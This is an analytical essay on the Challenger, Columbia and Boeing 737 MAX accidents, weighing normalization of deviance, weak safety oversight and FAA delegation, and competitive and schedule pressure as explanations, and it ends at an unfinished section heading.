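An organisation can obscure a danger without anyone hiding it, because people work in different places, use specialist language and rely on summaries. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. At the lowest level of a Flight Readiness Review, engineers might argue all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the charts had been cut to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes. Senior reviewers could challenge the booster group's analysis, but they depended on that group for most of what they knew about the boosters.

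Vaughan sees the same influences in the teleconference before the launch. Thiokol's engineers set themselves a deadline so that NASA could decide before costly preparations began around midnight. They divided up the charts and sent them without checking them together, and Marshall's managers found errors. When Thiokol's staff withdrew to talk privately, people at the other sites expected them to come back and stop the launch. The engineers in Utah did not know this, and people at the other sites did not know that the engineers still objected.

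### The Columbia accident

Vaughan ended her book by warning that budget cuts and schedule pressure had returned to NASA and would produce another accident. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during its return to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how a large piece of insulating foam had come off the external tank about 82 seconds after launch and struck the left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. During re-entry 16 days later, hot gas entered the damaged wing and melted its structure.

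The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), which NASA set up, found that managers had come to treat foam loss from the tank as a maintenance problem between flights, although it violated the shuttle's design requirements. According to a Department of Energy briefing on the lessons of the accident, the shuttle had landed safely 111 times despite averaging more than 100 debris strikes per mission, which reinforced NASA's confidence.

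A clearer warning came in late 2002, when a large piece of foam hit a booster during a flight of the shuttle Atlantis. Spaceflight Now reported that managers told engineers to look for a better design but did not declare an "in-flight anomaly", which would have held up later flights. CAIB found that a deadline for completing a section of the International Space Station had encouraged managers to keep flying. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for satellite images of the damaged area, and managers turned them down.

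Robert Hotz, who had served on the Rogers Commission, recognised the pattern within weeks. "They knew they had a problem, but they lived with it," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Scrutiny on NASA Decision Process*. In its official explanation, the board named NASA's history and culture as causes of the accident, including "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices".

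The board's conclusion was not an independent test of Vaughan's theory. Its chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, read her book two weeks after the accident and recommended it to his colleagues. She testified in April, later joined the board's staff, and wrote the report's chapter comparing the two accidents. The history of foam strikes is better evidence for the theory because NASA had recorded it before she became involved.

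The investigation also found some differences. Even before the first shuttle flew, NASA had defined damage to the heat-resistant tiles as a maintenance problem, so engineers did not have to get used to it gradually. The board also found that an informal chain of command had operated outside NASA's rules, whereas Vaughan thought the people who launched Challenger had followed the rules. In the same period, under the same organisational conditions, NASA had halted launches to fix other technical problems, so budget and schedule pressure cannot fully explain why it kept flying with loose foam.

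### Experiments and evidence from other industries

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, of Georgetown University, ran experiments on how people respond to near misses. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. In one experiment, students and NASA staff rated a manager whose space mission succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure through luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one.

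In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same information about possible failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People in that group were more likely to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley propose that the risk people feel can fall even if their estimate of the probability does not. Someone can accept that a part has the same chance of failing as before, yet worry about it less because it held last time.

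Surviving a risk is often only weak evidence that the risk is small. If every shuttle flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still be about a 38 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row. A near miss should be even less reassuring, because it also reveals a way the system can fail.

The experiments support the psychological side of Vaughan's theory but do not test the organisational side, because participants made judgments in an exercise, without years of meetings, precedents and signed approvals behind them. NASA's records come closer to testing it. Sedlar and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Dillon, Tinsley and two others, which found that reports of anomalies declined over the missions leading up to each shuttle disaster. The researchers thought people had probably stopped reporting familiar faults. The decline could also mean that engineers had fixed some of them, so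 it is only suggestive evidence.

Sedlar and colleagues reviewed research on high-risk industries beyond the shuttle programme, keeping 33 of the 147 results from searches of four databases. Production pressure, workplace culture and the absence of bad consequences came up repeatedly as reasons people accepted danger. But most of the papers were conceptual, and the reviewers did not score their quality. The review is good evidence that researchers in many industries find the idea of normalization useful, but it cannot show how often normalization leads to an accident.

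### How well the theory fits the 737 MAX

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to Boeing as well as NASA. They argue that Boeing expanded MCAS in steps and judged each change acceptable. The comparison is reasonable for the design work, but it leaves out an important difference. Shuttle engineers kept seeing damage on hardware that had flown, while Boeing had no run of flights in which MCAS had misfired and the crew had survived. Boeing therefore had little chance to grow used to the danger before October 2018.

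The decision at a 2016 meeting not to redesign MCAS, after a test pilot had struggled with it, resembles one round of Vaughan's cycle. But a single decision cannot show a standard slipping over time. Structural secrecy fits Boeing better, because Michael Teal approved MCAS without knowing its main weaknesses, and the FAA apparently never heard about the slow response in the simulator.

The months between the crashes match the five steps more closely. The Lion Air crash was the signal of danger, and Boeing's bulletin and the FAA's directive acknowledged it. The FAA then analysed the risk, accepted it until Boeing could change the software, and let the aircraft keep flying.

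Much as Dillon and Tinsley would predict, people could also treat the flight on the day before the Lion Air crash as proof that the emergency procedure worked, although the crew had needed an off-duty pilot's help.

Boeing and the FAA, however, had agreed that the software needed to change and were arguing about what to do in the meantime, whereas NASA had come to regard O-ring erosion as normal. The second crash also came less than five months after the first, which left little time for standards to decline gradually. Vaughan's theory helps explain why continued flight seemed reasonable to Boeing and the FAA, but it explains their decisions less completely than it explains Challenger.

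### Does the theory excuse the people involved?

Before publishing her book, Vaughan sent the draft to the people she had interviewed at NASA and its contractor, Thiokol. Most offered only minor corrections, but Roger Boisjoly was angry. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had fought the launch harder than any other Thiokol engineer, and he thought her explanation left him no power to act.

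Vaughan replies to this kind of criticism that an explanation should help prevent the next accident. She accepts that punishing or removing people can be appropriate, but thinks it is not enough, because their replacements will face the same pressures. People who accepted her account did not necessarily feel excused by it. She recalled that reading the draft renewed their grief and sense of responsibility.

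Her argument is weaker if it means that anyone in the same job would have made the same decision. Staff on the Columbia investigation came close to saying this about Linda Ham, the manager who had refused the request for images. One called her "just the person who happened to be standing there at the time." But Allan McDonald, who worked for the same company as Joe Kilminster and knew the same joint, refused to sign the recommendation that Kilminster signed. NASA's history made approval more likely, but individuals could still refuse to give it.

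Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports that McDonald also described untruthful behaviour by some people at NASA and Thiokol after the accident. Such behaviour is hard to explain as a shared misunderstanding of risk, but it does not refute Vaughan's account of the earlier decisions, because people can make an honest mistake and then lie about it.

Another criticism is that Vaughan plays down the engineers' dissent. She replies that the Commission exaggerated the division between cautious engineers and reckless managers. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. Before that night, she says, Boisjoly and Leon Ray had both agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk. The same engineers had also once caused a two-month launch delay, so the group had not always pressed ahead.

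She is less convincing about Boisjoly's memo of July 1985. In her view, his warning of catastrophe would not have alarmed colleagues much, because NASA used the word as a formal category for the effects of failure, and more than 700 shuttle parts had the same rating as the boosters. But Boisjoly also wrote of a "jump ball" and feared losing a crew, so he clearly meant more than the formal category. The danger had not come to seem normal to him, even if he had gone along with earlier launches.

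The theory better explains why his warning failed. Aerossurance points out that Thiokol argued against the launch using data it had previously used to support launches, so Marshall's managers could fairly ask what had changed. The temperature had changed, but the engineers had to make that case against analyses they had helped to write.

In an interview for Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, published forty years after the accident, Vaughan described the launch decision in much the same way. She stressed that engineers could not see the condition of the O-rings during a flight and could only inspect the damage afterwards and try to fix it. She remembered visiting NASA after the Columbia report and meeting a woman who burst into tears and said, "I can't believe we did this again."

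### A term that people use too loosely

Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" has lost some of its meaning as it has become popular. Sedlar and colleagues use it for people who repeatedly depart from standard procedures without harm. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book for health-care workers, compares it to status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Even the article in Columbia Magazine describes it as a departure from safety protocols. Vaughan originally argued that the O-rings had departed from their expected performance while the people approving them followed procedure.

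The difference affects what an organisation should do. If nurses have stopped doing a required check, their hospital can enforce the rule. Stricter enforcement would have helped NASA much less if the agency came to treat damage as an acceptable risk by following its approved procedures. NASA would have needed someone to compare each new result with the original design and ask whether anyone understood the cause of the damage.

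Using the theory loosely also makes it too easy to confirm. After almost any disaster, investigators can find a fault that people had tolerated, but organisations tolerate many faults that never cause a disaster. A fair test has to include organisations that avoid disaster. Vaughan went on to study air traffic control for this reason, and the biographical note to Vaughan (2024) calls that work her "negative case", a study of a system that mostly gets things right.

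## The view that oversight failed

People who blame oversight assume that engineers will always make mistakes and managers will always want to keep to schedule. They therefore think the decisive failure in each case lay with those who should have checked the work and said no. NASA employed people whose job was to notice recurring faults, and the FAA had engineers whose job was to question Boeing's assumptions.

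### NASA's "silent safety program"

After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. It called its chapter on them "The Silent Safety Program". No safety representative took part in the teleconference the day before Challenger's launch or sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

NASA's chief engineer in Washington was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Marshall and headquarters both lost safety staff after NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, even as flights became more frequent. Managers apparently thought routine flights would need less checking.

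Marshall's safety staff also answered to the people whose work they checked. Their director reported to the head of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At Kennedy, most safety offices reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttle for launch.

Staff cuts were only part of the problem, because safety staff also weakened some of the checks. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring Marshall to report most safety problems with its own hardware to the shuttle programme's managers at Johnson. Martin Raines, Johnson's director of safety, had requested the change, and later said he had been trying to streamline the system for routine flights. Marshall still listed open problems every month, but the only copy it sent to Johnson went to an engineer in the flight control division.

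Nobody on the safety staff charted the O-ring damage either, although it had become much more common. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, admitted that his staff had the data and said that, when properly assembled, it "just jumps off the page at you". Five weeks after the accident, Marshall's problem reports still listed the field joint under its old rating, which implied that it had a working backup seal.

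The Rogers Commission thought a properly working safety programme might have prevented the Challenger accident. Charting the damage to the seals would have taken almost no effort, and it might have led NASA to ask why the damage was getting worse. But the pattern the Commission had in mind pointed to the higher pressure used in the leak check, not to the cold.

It is harder to believe that a safety representative on the teleconference would have stopped the launch. Anyone from Marshall's safety office would have worked under George Hardy's boss, and Hardy was one of the managers who challenged Thiokol's advice.

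People outside the chain of command did not make up for the failures within it. Congress created an Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after the Apollo fire of 1967, but the Commission found no sign that it had ever looked at the booster joint. A separate panel on crew safety met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, then lapsed before the shuttle began regular flights.

### How the FAA delegates certification

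Many of the people who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA worked for Boeing. A manufacturer must show that its design meets the rules, and the FAA must find that it does, but US law lets the agency appoint qualified outsiders to make many of those findings. The FAA has done this for more than 50 years.

Like the FAA, most aviation regulators delegate some certification work to manufacturers, because a manufacturer's engineers usually know more about their aircraft than anyone else. A regulator that did all the work would need specialists in every system on every new design. The FAA planned to leave low-risk, well-understood work to manufacturers so that its own engineers could concentrate on anything new or critical.

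The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a system, fully introduced in 2009, under which it authorises a company instead, and an experienced company can choose its own representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 of them. The House Transportation Committee quotes an engineer who had worked under both systems and thought the new one had removed an important check. Under the old one, he said, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for making decisions the FAA would not have made.

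The new system also put Boeing's managers between the representatives and the FAA. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), representatives first had to try to solve problems inside Boeing. They could contact the FAA directly only to clarify a technical method, and then had to give Boeing's certification unit a summary of the conversation. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each aircraft programme.

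The inspector general of the Transportation Department, the FAA's parent department, had warned about this system for years. In 2011 the inspector general reported that the FAA had not trained its engineers properly for their new duties and that some of its offices did not deal effectively with poor work by company representatives. A 2015 review found that the FAA had no sound way to work out how many staff it needed, and that its checks often turned up paperwork errors instead of serious risks.

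Another report, in June 2020, described how the FAA delegated a growing share of the MAX's certification work to Boeing. In 2013 the agency delegated 28 of 87 tasks. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### Conflicted representatives and overruled specialists

The House Transportation Committee found four occasions on which Boeing's representatives knew something important about the MAX and apparently did not tell the FAA, though not every omission broke a rule. The information concerned the plan to play down MCAS, the slow response in the simulator, the test pilot's trouble with repeated activations, and the broken sensor alert.

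In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Michael Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, knew about the survey but did not think such pressure was a significant problem. In February 2016, one representative wrote of a "crisis in confidence". Some groups at Boeing gave so little detail about their test plans that the representative doubted the FAA understood what it was accepting.

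Pressure may not explain every case in which someone kept quiet. Colleagues reassured the engineer who asked about faulty sensors, and he may have believed them. An FAA employee might have been harder to reassure, or might at least have asked for the answer in writing.

The committee also accused FAA managers of overruling their own specialists to help Boeing. Its most detailed example is the lithium batteries on the Boeing 787. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had wanted Boeing to enclose the batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. FAA managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who decided it was unnecessary. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s produced fire or smoke. The FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel container. The committee described similar disputes over lightning protection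 on the 787 and the cables that control the MAX's rudder.

None of these disputes concerned MCAS. FAA specialists never had the chance to object to it, so managers could not have overruled them. The disputes show how the agency tended to treat Boeing, but they do not explain how it approved the system that caused the crashes.

An FAA survey of its safety staff that ended in February 2020 suggests that many employees saw the same tendency. Among respondents in aircraft certification, 56 percent thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". But only a quarter of the 7,147 staff in the FAA's safety organisation replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. Most respondents thought their immediate managers supported safety, which suggests that they distrusted people higher up.

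### Why the FAA did not understand MCAS

The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a better explanation of how the FAA came to approve MCAS. Its members, from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, spent about five months examining the certification. They found that the FAA had first reserved the review of the MCAS safety documents for its own engineers, then delegated it to Boeing.

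Boeing gave the FAA only a summary of its hazard analysis just before official flight testing began, too late to influence the design. Important assumptions, including those about how pilots would respond, stayed in Boeing's internal papers. Boeing had also spread its description of MCAS across several documents. The reviewers believed that if the FAA had been involved, it would probably have made Boeing change the design and the aircraft would have been safer.

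That is an informed guess, and other events at the FAA give some reason to doubt it. The agency's test pilots in Seattle knew about the more powerful version of MCAS because it affected tests they took part in, but they did not tell the office that oversaw Boeing or the office that decided what training pilots needed. The House Transportation Committee blamed this partly on the FAA having no one in charge of the whole certification. Even after the first crash, when the FAA knew about the single sensor and had forecast more accidents, it let the MAX keep flying.

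### The case for delegation

In January 2020, however, a special committee appointed by the transportation secretary, Elaine Chao, judged the FAA's certification system effective and defended delegation as an essential part of it. The committee also doubted that the MAX would have been safer if the FAA had certified it as a new aircraft instead of a new version of the 737. It recommended improvements, such as requiring manufacturers to have formal safety management systems, but saw no need to replace the certification system.

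The safety record partly supports the special committee. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and only one passenger died in an accident. Delegation was clearly compatible with very safe flying. But many of those flights used aircraft designs that had already flown safely for years, so the record is weaker evidence of how well the FAA examined new features.

The special committee may also have been right that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. The FAA certified the 787 as a new aircraft, and Boeing's chief engineer on the project said the work took 200,000 hours, yet the plane's batteries still caught fire. New-aircraft certification would not in itself have corrected Boeing's assumption about how quickly MAX pilots would respond.

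New airliners normally have a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which warning to deal with first. The FAA exempted the MAX after Boeing argued that fitting one would be impractical and expensive. Such a system might have made the alarms on the two fatal flights less confusing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for modified aircraft, but that the rule did not require them to examine how all the changes worked together. It recommended assessing every change as part of the whole aircraft.

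The two panels were closer on delegation than their conclusions suggest. The joint review accepted that even extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays involved. The panels mainly disagreed over whether the FAA was involved enough, and the joint review has the better evidence. The FAA was supposed to concentrate on critical systems, but it relied heavily on Boeing to identify them. Boeing underestimated how critical MCAS was, so the FAA looked less closely at the system where Boeing's judgment most needed checking.

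### What the reforms changed

The Rogers Commission wanted a safety organisation with strong central authority. In 1986 NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to its administrator, so safety staff at headquarters no longer had to go through the chief engineer. The change did not make safety staff at the field centres independent. In 2003 the Columbia accident investigators found that these staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding.

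Congress kept delegation but tried to fix it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 restored the FAA's power to approve individual company representatives and made it illegal for companies to interfere with their work. Manufacturers had to tell the FAA about any system that could change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, as MCAS did. The FAA also had to review assumptions about how pilots would respond before it could delegate work on critical new features.

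The law also set up a panel of experts to examine how companies treated their representatives. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its certification unit had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish representatives through their pay or by ranking them lower when deciding whom to furlough.

### The door plug and the FAA's response

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to allow a repair and had put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. In June 2025 the board blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its workers properly, and said ineffective FAA oversight had contributed.

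The accident is an imperfect test of the 2020 law because it involved a manufacturing fault, and the law dealt mainly with the approval of designs. It is also poor evidence against delegation, because the FAA had issued the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX itself since 2019 and so had approved this aircraft with the bolts missing. By then an interior panel would have covered the area, so taking the final approval away from Boeing did not help much if nobody had checked the work earlier.

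The FAA acted faster than it had in 2019. It grounded similar aircraft the next day, and later that month limited Boeing to building 38 MAXs a month. Its administrator, Michael Whitaker, told the Senate in June 2024 that the agency had been "too hands off" before the accident. In October the inspector general concluded that the FAA's system for finding and resolving production problems at Boeing was still not effective.

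Pressure on Boeing's representatives had not disappeared either. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The agency said that in one case a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the representative had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The 2020 law was meant to stop such pressure. The FAA did discover this case, but the fines it proposed totaled much less than the price of one aircraft.

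The FAA nevertheless began returning some authority to Boeing. Earlier in 2025 it had renewed the company's delegated powers for three years, and at the end of September it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAXs and 787s again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. In October it raised the MAX production limit to 42 a month. The agency said that sharing the final approvals would let its inspectors spend more time watching Boeing build the aircraft, when defects such as a missing bolt would be easier to notice.

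## The view that competition and political pressure drove the decisions

People who blame outside pressure focus less on the engineers, managers and inspectors than on whoever made it harder for them to be cautious. For NASA that was mainly Congress and the White House, and for Boeing it was Airbus and the airlines. The pressure was real in both cases, but it is harder to show that it changed a particular decision, and some of the most dangerous decisions have no clear connection to it.

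### NASA's promise of 24 flights a year

NASA had promised that the shuttle would fly often and cheaply. It aimed for 24 launches a year but managed only nine in 1985, its busiest year. The House Committee on Science and Technology found that the push for 24 launches a year had "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". Congress and the administration had given the impression that the shuttle would soon have a reliable schedule and internationally competitive prices. As NASA tried to turn itself from a research agency into what the committee called a "quasicompetitive business operation", it put productivity ahead of safety.

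The committee had little reason to exaggerate Congress's share of the blame, so its admission is fairly good evidence. It also conceded that its members may have taken each successful flight as a sign that the whole programme was sound.

The pressure probably most affected the decision to keep flying while engineers corrected the booster joint. NASA chose what the House Committee on Science and Technology described as a measured, 27-month programme of repairs, and grounding the shuttle for that long would have wrecked the schedule. NASA's contracts encouraged the same choice, because their incentives mostly rewarded contractors for meeting cost and schedule targets.

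The flight rate may also have affected the argument on the night before the launch. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, feared that a temperature limit could ground the shuttle until April. At 24 flights a year, that would have meant losing four or five launches. But Mulloy said he objected to a new rule being introduced at the last minute, so the link to the flight rate is an inference.

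The committee still put more of the blame on poor technical decisions, and nobody had suggested grounding the fleet. If the schedule had been the main obstacle to grounding it, one might expect someone to have proposed a halt and been overruled. But pressure can also discourage people from proposing one, so the absence of a proposal is not conclusive.

### The rumour about the president's speech

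President Reagan was due to give his State of the Union address on the evening of 28 January 1986. Challenger's crew included Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher whose flight had attracted enormous publicity. After the accident, a rumour spread that the White House had pushed NASA to launch in time for the speech, perhaps so that Reagan could speak to the crew live from the Capitol.

The Rogers Commission found no evidence for this rumour. The officials who made the launch decision denied under oath that anyone outside NASA had pressured them. The people who would have arranged a live link said nobody had planned one, and NASA did not normally schedule such broadcasts during a crew's first two days in space. Reagan had appointed the Commission, so its finding calls for some caution, but there are other reasons to doubt the rumour.

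The rumour that the White House pressed NASA to launch Challenger before an evening speech is unproven. Thiokol first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, which would still have put the shuttle in orbit before the speech. Thiokol's staff and Marshall's managers argued about the cold among themselves, and the managers did not report the argument to the senior officials the White House would most likely have called. An informal hint cannot be ruled out, but the flight-rate goal explains NASA's impatience without one.

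### How American Airlines changed Boeing's plans

Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010, promising airlines up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. Boeing, which had been considering a replacement for the 737 since 2005, was not impressed at first. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran its airliner division, told employees, "I don't think we will re-engine the 737." He expected Boeing to build a new small airliner by about the end of the decade, and said customers did not see the point of putting new engines on an old design.

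That spring Gerard Arpey, the chief executive of American Airlines, called Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, but Arpey said it was about to order hundreds from Airbus, according to a New York Times account on which the House Transportation Committee relied. On 20 July American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, including 130 A320neos. It also agreed to buy 200 Boeing 737s, half of them with the new engines that Boeing had now decided to offer. Boeing formally launched the MAX on 30 August, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

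An industry analyst quoted by the committee estimated that a new airliner would have cost about $10 billion to develop, against about $3 billion for a re-engined 737. Larcker and Tayan, in *Boeing 737 MAX*, estimate that designing and certifying a new aircraft takes five to nine years, while modifying an old one takes three to five. Airbus took more than 1,200 orders for the A320neo in 2011 alone, so Boeing had good reason to fear losing much of the market while it developed a new aircraft. The MAX took about five and a half years from launch to certification, which is within Larcker and Tayan's range for a new design.

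Airbus had an advantage over Boeing because the A320 stood higher off the ground than the 737 and could take larger engines without major changes. Larcker and Tayan explain that Boeing could have given the 737 longer landing gear, but would then have had to redesign the wings and fuselage, into which the gear folded. Boeing moved the engines forward instead, which is why it needed MCAS.

### How the training promise reached the engineers

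Competition affected the design more directly through Boeing's promise that existing 737 pilots would not need simulator training. Simulators were scarce as well as expensive. Even in January 2020 there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators worldwide, and American Airlines had one for its 4,200 737 pilots. An airline that had to train all its pilots in simulators could have waited years to use the MAX freely alongside its older 737s.

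Boeing's contract with Southwest promised a rebate of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. But Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, who ran the MAX programme, told the House Transportation Committee that they had taken no part in the negotiations and were largely unaware of the contract. If so, the rebate did not influence them directly. Avoiding simulator training was already a programme goal, and they could work towards it without knowing about the rebate.

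Mark Forkner, Boeing's technical pilot, felt personal pressure to meet that goal. In December 2014 he wrote that if Boeing failed to win approval for computer-based training, the blame would fall "squarely on my shoulders". Five months earlier, while working on pilot checklists with a colleague, Forkner wanted to present a technique for trimming the aircraft as a basic skill that pilots would find intuitive. The colleague feared that younger pilots who relied on automation no longer had that skill. "Probably true, but it's the box we're painted into," Forkner replied. The exchange was not about MCAS, but Boeing later counted on pilots' trimming skills to control an aircraft when MCAS failed.

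Boeing's rejection of synthetic airspeed, a computed check on the aircraft's speed, is the clearest example of the training goal changing the design. In 2013 a technical pilot warned that making it standard would probably jeopardise the plan for training. A year later, an internal Boeing document recommended it for the 737 as one of eight changes that could prevent pilots losing control of Boeing aircraft. Managers turned it down three times, according to a Boeing engineer's complaint reported by the Seattle Times. The system used angle-of-attack readings, and the House Transportation Committee raises the possibility that its failure would have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a sensor was faulty. However, synthetic airspeed would not in itself have stopped MCAS.

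The goal also affected Boeing's dealings with the FAA. In May 2015 an FAA manager in Seattle wrote that Boeing had been arguing for three years that it could not meet the latest certification rules because of their effect on crew training. The manager listed six systems that might require more training. MCAS was not one of them, and the FAA eventually accepted Boeing's answers on all six.

Leverkuhn and Teal said the aim had been safety, not money. Leverkuhn argued that older 737s and the MAX should look and handle alike because a pilot might fly an older 737 from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX on to Detroit, and should not have to keep remembering which one it was. That is a sensible reason to make the aircraft similar, but it does not justify leaving pilots unaware of a difference that remained. Teal had also treated MCAS as a training risk. In a May 2013 email, he listed changes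 connected with MCAS among the things that might make it harder to keep to computer-based training, although he later told the committee he did not recall the concern.

### Countdown clocks and cuts in testing

Leverkuhn had countdown clocks installed in the conference room where the programme's leaders held business and technical reviews. He called them an "excitement generator", but agreed that they were also meant to remind people of the schedule and "the value of a day". WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane* quotes Rick Larsen, the Democrat who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, as saying the clocks signalled to employees that deadlines mattered more than safety.

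The clocks are good evidence of a hurried atmosphere but weak evidence about MCAS. They counted down to the first time workers powered up the aircraft and to its first flight. The first flight took place on 30 January 2016, so both countdowns had ended two months before Boeing approved the more powerful version of MCAS, though the programme still had a certification date to meet.

Boeing's cuts in testing are more worrying. In 2012, to save money, it cut 2,000 hours from rechecking the MAX's electronics after changes. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of support for flight tests and 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator. Larcker and Tayan add that engineers reported producing drawings at about twice the normal pace. Nobody has shown that the lost hours would have exposed the fault in MCAS, and more hours of the same simulator tests, which left out the other alarms, would probably have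 missed it too.

The pressure grew once Boeing was selling the aircraft. Boeing raised production at its Renton factory from 42 aircraft a month to 47 in 2017 and 52 in 2018, and planned to reach 57 in 2019. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, estimated that each MAX earned Boeing $12 million to $15 million, so by 2018 a day's production was worth more than $20 million in profit. In June 2018, more than three dozen unfinished aircraft stood outside the factory waiting for parts. The pressure to keep up production helps explain the exhausted workers and poor quality control that Ed Pierson complained about, but MCAS would have been just as dangerous on a perfectly built aircraft.

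### Does a rival explain a single sensor?

Airbus was competing for the same airlines, and its A320neo had no disaster like the 737 MAX's, so competition did not make such a disaster inevitable. The comparison is limited because Airbus had moved first and started with a taller aircraft, which was better suited to larger engines. If the 737 had been the taller of the two, Boeing could have faced the same competition without needing MCAS.

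Boeing had also developed earlier 737s under severe competition. According to Larcker and Tayan, its share of airliner sales fell from about 70 percent in the early 1990s to less than half by the end of the decade, and it developed the 737 NG during that period. In 2011, however, Boeing had to respond quickly with an airframe that had little room for new engines.

None of this explains why MCAS relied on one sensor. The MAX already had two, so Boeing needed only software to compare their readings. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, attributes the choice to cost and simplicity. The House Transportation Committee links the choice to the assumptions Boeing made to avoid simulator training. But the document it cites is the engineer's December 2015 email, and the question it quotes from that email is about the sensor, not money or training.

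Boeing's hazard rating better explains the use of a single sensor, because the rating did not require a second one. Schedule pressure may have made Boeing's engineers less willing to reconsider the rating, since a higher one would have meant more work and perhaps more training. That is plausible, but no known message shows that anyone kept the rating low for that reason.

Communications of the ACM accepts that competition can lead even very good companies into bad decisions, but calls the MAX "primarily a failure of management". It argues that Boeing's staff chose the design and some of them knew its weaknesses, so the problem was not that the technology was beyond them. Competition explains why they were in a hurry, but they could still have designed the system to compare two sensors.

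### Airline profits and accident rates

Researchers have tested the connection between money and safety more systematically in airlines, which publish their finances and have to report accidents. The economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. In Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, the expected number of accidents is

E(n) = D × exp(Xβ)

where D is the airline's number of departures in a year, X is a set of facts about the airline, such as its experience and profit margin, and β measures how strongly each of them affects the accident rate. She used the previous year's profit margin, so that the cost of an accident could not make it look as if low profits had come first.

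Rose found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially among small and medium-sized airlines. The airlines averaged only 1.35 accidents a year, of which 0.17 were fatal, so she counted fatal and non-fatal accidents together to get more data. Her result is therefore not specifically about disasters.

Peter Madsen, of Brigham Young University (BYU), studied 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007, a period with 915 accidents. According to BYU, the risk of an accident was highest when an airline was very close to its profit target. An accident became 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that an airline's results were above or below the target. Madsen suggested that people take more risks when a goal is within reach, without necessarily realising it. His result held when he repeated the analysis with 5,829 less serious incidents.

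Rose's results suggest that airlines in serious financial trouble are more dangerous, while Madsen's suggest they are safer. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, looked at the whole US industry month by month and found more accidents and incidents when fuel prices, interest rates and stock market volatility rose. He compared managers' decisions and staff stress as possible explanations, using safety violations to measure the first and employees' online reviews to measure the second. The evidence favoured managers' decisions, though both measures are indirect.

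Financial strain is different from competition. Deregulation in 1978 let United States airlines compete much more freely on fares and routes. An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that supports deregulation, quotes an analysis which found that accident rates up to 1986 stayed close to the earlier trend or slightly below it. It also cites research by Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins that found better safety at 18 established airlines. Stamolampros mentions a 1997 study that found no significant effect on safety. More competition therefore does not reliably make flying more dangerous, at least when a regulator still enforces safety rules, but with MCAS the regulator was relying on the manufacturer's judgment.

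These studies concern airlines, whose maintenance and training can get worse within a year, whereas a manufacturer's design mistake may take many years to cause a crash. Boeing was also spending billions on buying back its own shares while it developed the MAX, so it was not short of money. Madsen's idea about people close to a goal seems to fit Boeing better than Rose's idea about poor companies, but neither researcher tested their idea on a manufacturer.

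Investors may discourage risk less than one would expect. Stamolampros cites a study of 76 fatal US airline accidents between 1966 and 1981, in which liable manufacturers lost an average of 3.7 percent of their market value. Boeing lost far more over the MAX, but only after two crashes and a long grounding.

### Pressure as cause, condition and excuse

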